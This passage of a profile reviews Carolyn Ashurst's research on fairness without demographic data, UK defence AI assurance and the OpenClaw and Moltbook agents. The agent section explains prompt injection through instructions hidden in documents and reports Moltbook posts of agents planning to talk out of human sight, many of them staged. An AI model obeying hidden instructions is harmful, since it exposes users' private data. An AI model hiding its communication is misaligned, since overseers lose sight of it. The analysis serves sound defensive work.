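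It also depends on the labels being fair. A score of zero means only that the model is no more unequal than its training data, and in criminal justice people dispute what the data record. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), which Ashurst co-wrote, describes a long-running debate about whether racial gaps in drug arrests reflect drug use or discriminatory policing. To the extent that discriminatory policing explains the gaps, a model that predicted arrests without widening them would still reproduce the discrimination.

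### Fairness without demographic data

Calculating introduced total variation requires knowing which group people belong to. A sample may be enough to measure the gap, but the remedy in the music example requires knowing the sex of every person the model scores, and many organisations have no such data.

*Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), gives the example of an insurer that wants to know how its pricing affects different ethnic groups but has never asked customers for their ethnicity. CDEI found that some organisations do not collect such data because they wrongly believe that data protection law forbids it. Others think their customers would object, or worry that their reputation would suffer if the data revealed bias.

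Ashurst and Adrian Weller reviewed ways around the problem in *Fairness Without Demographic Data* (2023). The best-known fairness methods need details such as sex or race for each individual, according to the abstract in ACM's *EAAMO '23* (2023), the proceedings of a conference on equity and access in algorithms. The conference selected the survey for an oral presentation, according to Weller's Cambridge web page, *Adrian Weller*. dblp's *EAAMO 2023* lists two other papers by Ashurst at the conference, one on media reports about predictive policing and the other drawing on interviews with UK police about algorithmic transparency.

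The most direct solution is to ask people for their details, and CDEI expected this to remain the best option for many organisations in the short term. People might be more willing to give their details to an intermediary, a separate body that would manage access to the data, but the UK had few intermediaries of any kind, and CDEI noted that none offered this service.

The other main option is to use a proxy, inferring the missing attribute from data the organisation already has. A first name gives some indication of gender, and American organisations already estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, cites Ashurst and Weller's survey both as research on such methods and to support the point that proxy models are fairly simple and cheap to use.

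Proxies are also easy to misuse. Papageorgiou reports that they are often unreliable and that their accuracy varies between demographic groups. The errors may not be random. For example, if a proxy identifies members of a minority mainly when they live in certain neighbourhoods, an auditor using it may miss discrimination against members who live elsewhere.

Using proxies does not avoid the restrictions of European privacy law either. In Papageorgiou's interpretation, a guess about someone's ethnicity is sensitive personal data even if it is wrong, and an ordinary postcode can become sensitive when a company uses it to make that guess. The EU's AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only where strictly necessary.

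Papageorgiou's list of sensitive categories does not include sex or age, so this rule would not prevent the remedy in the music example, but discrimination law might. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) treats it as an open question whether that law permits decision-makers to take demographic attributes into account at all.

CDEI would accept proxies for monitoring bias only in some circumstances, such as when there is no realistic better alternative, when the results are too aggregated to identify anyone, or when a proxy reveals the bias better than the real attribute. For instance, a recruiter who rejects foreign-sounding names is reacting to the name, whatever the applicant's actual ethnicity.

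Later surveys have divided the problem more finely. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) separates cases where demographic data are limited or unreliable from those where there are none. An organisation that knows some people's attributes can use semi-supervised learning, which combines a small set of complete records with a larger incomplete one. If an organisation has the attributes but must keep them private, the survey points to methods that pursue fairness between groups with formal privacy guarantees. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American non-profit, added further options, including combining existing datasets and searching the data for patterns that indicate groups.

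*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) examines which definitions of fairness remain usable when demographic data are incomplete. It claims to be the first comprehensive survey of that question, although Ashurst and Weller had covered much the same problem two years earlier. Researchers are still producing new methods. *F(AI)rness without the full picture* (2026), from A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, describes a way to train models to help the most disadvantaged groups without knowing who belongs to them. This may improve the worst outcomes, but an organisation would still need some demographic data to check whether it had closed the gap between women and men.

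## What does she work on now?

Ashurst is a Senior Research Fellow at the Turing. She works in CETaS and is in charge of its work on trust in AI used for the UK's national security. Outsiders often can't inspect this AI because the data and sometimes the system itself are secret. Her biographies in a January 2026 CETaS paper and with a February 2026 article on LLRX list this post but not when she joined CETaS. She may have changed jobs since.

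### CETaS and the Turing's change of direction

CETaS does research to inform UK security policy and works closely with the people who make it. Its staff meet partners from government and industry every quarter to discuss new technology (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, *CETaS Outlook*, 2026). Two British intelligence bodies, GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, commissioned its *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024). A CETaS report also identified 15 emerging approaches to building AI, and recommended secure facilities for testing advanced systems and a permanent team to assess AI for national security (Horton, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, 2026).

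No public source credits Ashurst with any of these publications, but they show that researchers where she works can question officials whom most academics never meet. That closeness may make it harder for the researchers to criticise the agencies.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's science secretary, told the Alan Turing Institute, which houses CETaS, to put defence and national security at the core of its work and to change its leadership. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that some critics wanted to wind the institute down, and that a midterm review in November 2026 found "positive progress" on value for money.

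Defence and national security is now one of the Alan Turing Institute's main missions, along with the environment, sustainability and fundamental AI research, according to its October 2026 job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. The role is to lead work on British language models, which the institute is pursuing partly because relying on foreign ones limits how closely the UK can examine them. CETaS was already working for the intelligence agencies more than a year before Kyle intervened, and no source says that the change of direction caused Ashurst's move there.

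### What "trust in AI" means here

Neither biography defines "trust in AI". The nearest thing to a definition is in the January 2026 paper, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, which Ashurst co-wrote. Its subject is AI assurance, the work of gathering and communicating evidence about a system throughout its life. Following Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald, the authors say this evidence should show how far a system:

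- does what its makers say it will do, and nothing that it shouldn't;
- respects established ethical principles and the values of the organisation using it;
- complies with the law and suits the particular setting.

On this view, officials should trust a system only as far as the evidence supports. Similarly, the heads of the Joint Intelligence Committee and GCHQ wrote in their foreword to the 2024 CETaS report that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply as much to AI as to traditional intelligence sources. For example, an analyst who asks how an informant learned something should also ask what data a model was trained on.

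Karner and colleagues discuss systems that sort intelligence, support battlefield commanders and recognise faces in the street. Mistakes by these systems could lead to deaths or miscarriages of justice. Assurance also has to continue after a system goes into use, because a model can become less accurate when the world no longer resembles its training data.

### Who should check AI for defence and security?

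Karner, Ashurst and their co-authors studied what holds back the market for AI assurance in defence, national security and policing, and what other sectors could learn from it. They reviewed government guidance and public information about the market, and held 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025.

They found large differences between organisations. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when few outside firms could test it, so they built their own expertise. GCHQ has released one of its tools, Bailo, for others to use. Bailo stores models together with "model cards", documents that describe them, and each card goes through a technical review and a policy review.

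Defence has long experience of testing dangerous equipment but is short of AI specialists and secure computing. One interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than delivering something. The Ministry of Defence has appointed senior officers for responsible AI, who help each part of the organisation develop its own approach.

Many police organisations are only beginning this work. For live facial recognition, the police had the National Physical Laboratory independently test its accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Police organisations can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same few vetted suppliers and worry about becoming dependent on them.

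The paper compares five ways to organise the work:

| Approach | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing laboratories | Staff gain experience of defence and security uses | A laboratory that can't meet demand delays everyone |
| Government staff | They can adapt tests to their own organisation | Expensive to set up, and knowledge may stay in one department |
| Outside companies | Available immediately, with varied methods | Without certification, buyers struggle to judge quality |
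| A mixture of government and outside testing | Government can buy in skills it lacks | Practitioners may not trust the outsiders |
| Competitions between models | A quick way to find the most promising ones | Hard to use for AI built into a larger platform |

The market is hard to grow because buyers and sellers are each waiting for the other. Assurance companies can't easily demonstrate their quality without agreed standards, and officials who can't tell a good company from a bad one often adapt their own procedures instead. Companies also have little access to the secret data and operational details they need to design useful tests, and short contracts give them little reason to try. Government also buys slowly, and one interviewee said "you can't develop and buy models the same way as tanks."

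Karner and colleagues therefore support a certification scheme for assurance providers, which the UK government is already developing. They also suggest that government publish more of its requirements, train senior officials and procurement staff, and offer longer partnerships. Departments could first try outside companies on low-risk systems. A central advice service could help organisations work out what kind of assurance they need.

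The evidence is enough to identify problems but not to show how common they are. Only fifteen interviews cover three large sectors, and some of the interviewees sell the services under discussion. The claim that national security generally does assurance well comes from one anonymous government interviewee.

The paper also gives a very optimistic picture of growth, citing estimates that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024 and could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. The research had support from an Imperial College London centre that aims to make the UK economy more competitive. Imperial's *CSEP Cross-Institutional Partnerships* presents economic growth and AI safety as "mutually reinforcing goals".

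They often are, since a department that believes the test results is more likely to buy the system. But a good assurer must sometimes advise against buying, and companies that compete for customers may be tempted to be too lenient with them. Under one interviewee's proposal, which would reduce this risk, government would set the standards, outside companies would test against them, and government would then validate the system. However, validation takes skills that many departments lack, and if they hire another company to do it, the same risk returns.

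### AI agents and the people who use them

Ashurst's other recent publication is *Agentic AI in the Wild*, written with her Turing colleagues Ardi Janjeva and Rick Hennessy. It covers two AI systems that anyone can install and that had attracted enormous attention in the weeks before publication. CETaS published the article on 12 February 2026, and LLRX republished it.

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. It usually runs on the user's computer and connects private accounts, such as email and WhatsApp, to a language model such as Anthropic's Claude. It can book flights or negotiate purchases, stores its user's preferences, and suggests actions unprompted. Moltbook is a social network where such agents post and reply to each other.

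Screenshots from Moltbook seemed to show agents founding a religion and planning to communicate where humans couldn't see them. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity". People turned out to be behind many of the most popular episodes. Some had given their agents provocative instructions, others had pretended to be agents, and some wanted to draw visitors to a website or product.

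The best figures in the article come from an investigation of Moltbook's database. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but only 17,000 people owned them, an average of about 88 each. The site was therefore much less popular than it looked, but the figures don't show how many posts people had scripted, because someone could register a hundred agents and never use them.

Janjeva, Ashurst and Hennessy also draw on CETaS's earlier Willowbrook project, in which AI agents in a simulated society played believable characters and interacted plausibly. They see Moltbook as a larger and less controlled version of the same thing. If they are right, a post about an agent's mixed feelings towards its "human" is weak evidence that the agent has any.

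They took the security problems more seriously. A badly configured database had exposed 35,000 email addresses and the credentials for agents' accounts. Moltbook's creator said he had left all of its coding to AI. The authors accept that this is a quick way to make a demonstration, but warn against using such code in a live service unless human programmers do a lot more work on it.

OpenClaw's risks come from the same features that make it useful. The article uses the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can act in the world. (Willison's third condition is specifically that the agent can send information out.) Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a document or web page. An agent asked to summarise a document might therefore follow instructions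 that its writer hid there. Users can reduce the danger by keeping the agent away from their main computer and accounts, but then it can do much less.

Janjeva and colleagues argue that policies which deal only with the technology "will miss half the problem". Some users take risks because they don't understand them, and others want to defraud or harm people. Moltbook drew their attention to another motive, mischief. When journalists worldwide report on agents that seem conscious, people have a reason to stage more incidents like these. The resulting stories can make the public worry too much or too little about agents.

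The authors want people to think harder about where agents should be used at all, and developers to make them secure by default. They also relay more specific proposals from Jamieson O'Reilly, including safer settings for beginners and treating a user's conversations with an agent as sensitive data. Without such changes, they fear people will keep giving agents more freedom until something goes badly wrong. They call this a "normalisation of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way organisations get used to risks that have not yet hurt them.

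Most of these remedies are for developers, even though the article focuses so heavily on users. That makes sense for careless users, because good default settings protect them without any effort. It does little about mischief, for which the authors offer no particular remedy. The exposed database also fits poorly with the emphasis on users, since the developer made the mistake and users could not have prevented it by behaving well.

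### Advisory work

Ashurst also advises several organisations. Her biographies on OECD and LLRX name five between them:

- **The OECD**, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its Expert Group on AI Futures considers how AI might develop and how governments should prepare.
- **The FBI**, the main federal investigative agency in the United States. What she advises it on is not public.
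- **CSIS**, which the OECD page doesn't spell out. It is probably the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, but the Canadian Security Intelligence Service uses the same initials.
- **The Partnership on AI**, where her former co-organiser Rosie Campbell used to work.
- **The Turing's research ethics process**, through which the institute reviews its own projects. This is close to the subject of her earlier work on ethics in machine-learning research.

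The LLRX biography doesn't mention CSIS, but both lists are only selections, so she may still advise it. According to LLRX, she has arranged events for people from different fields with four organisations: the Partnership on AI; the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to offer.
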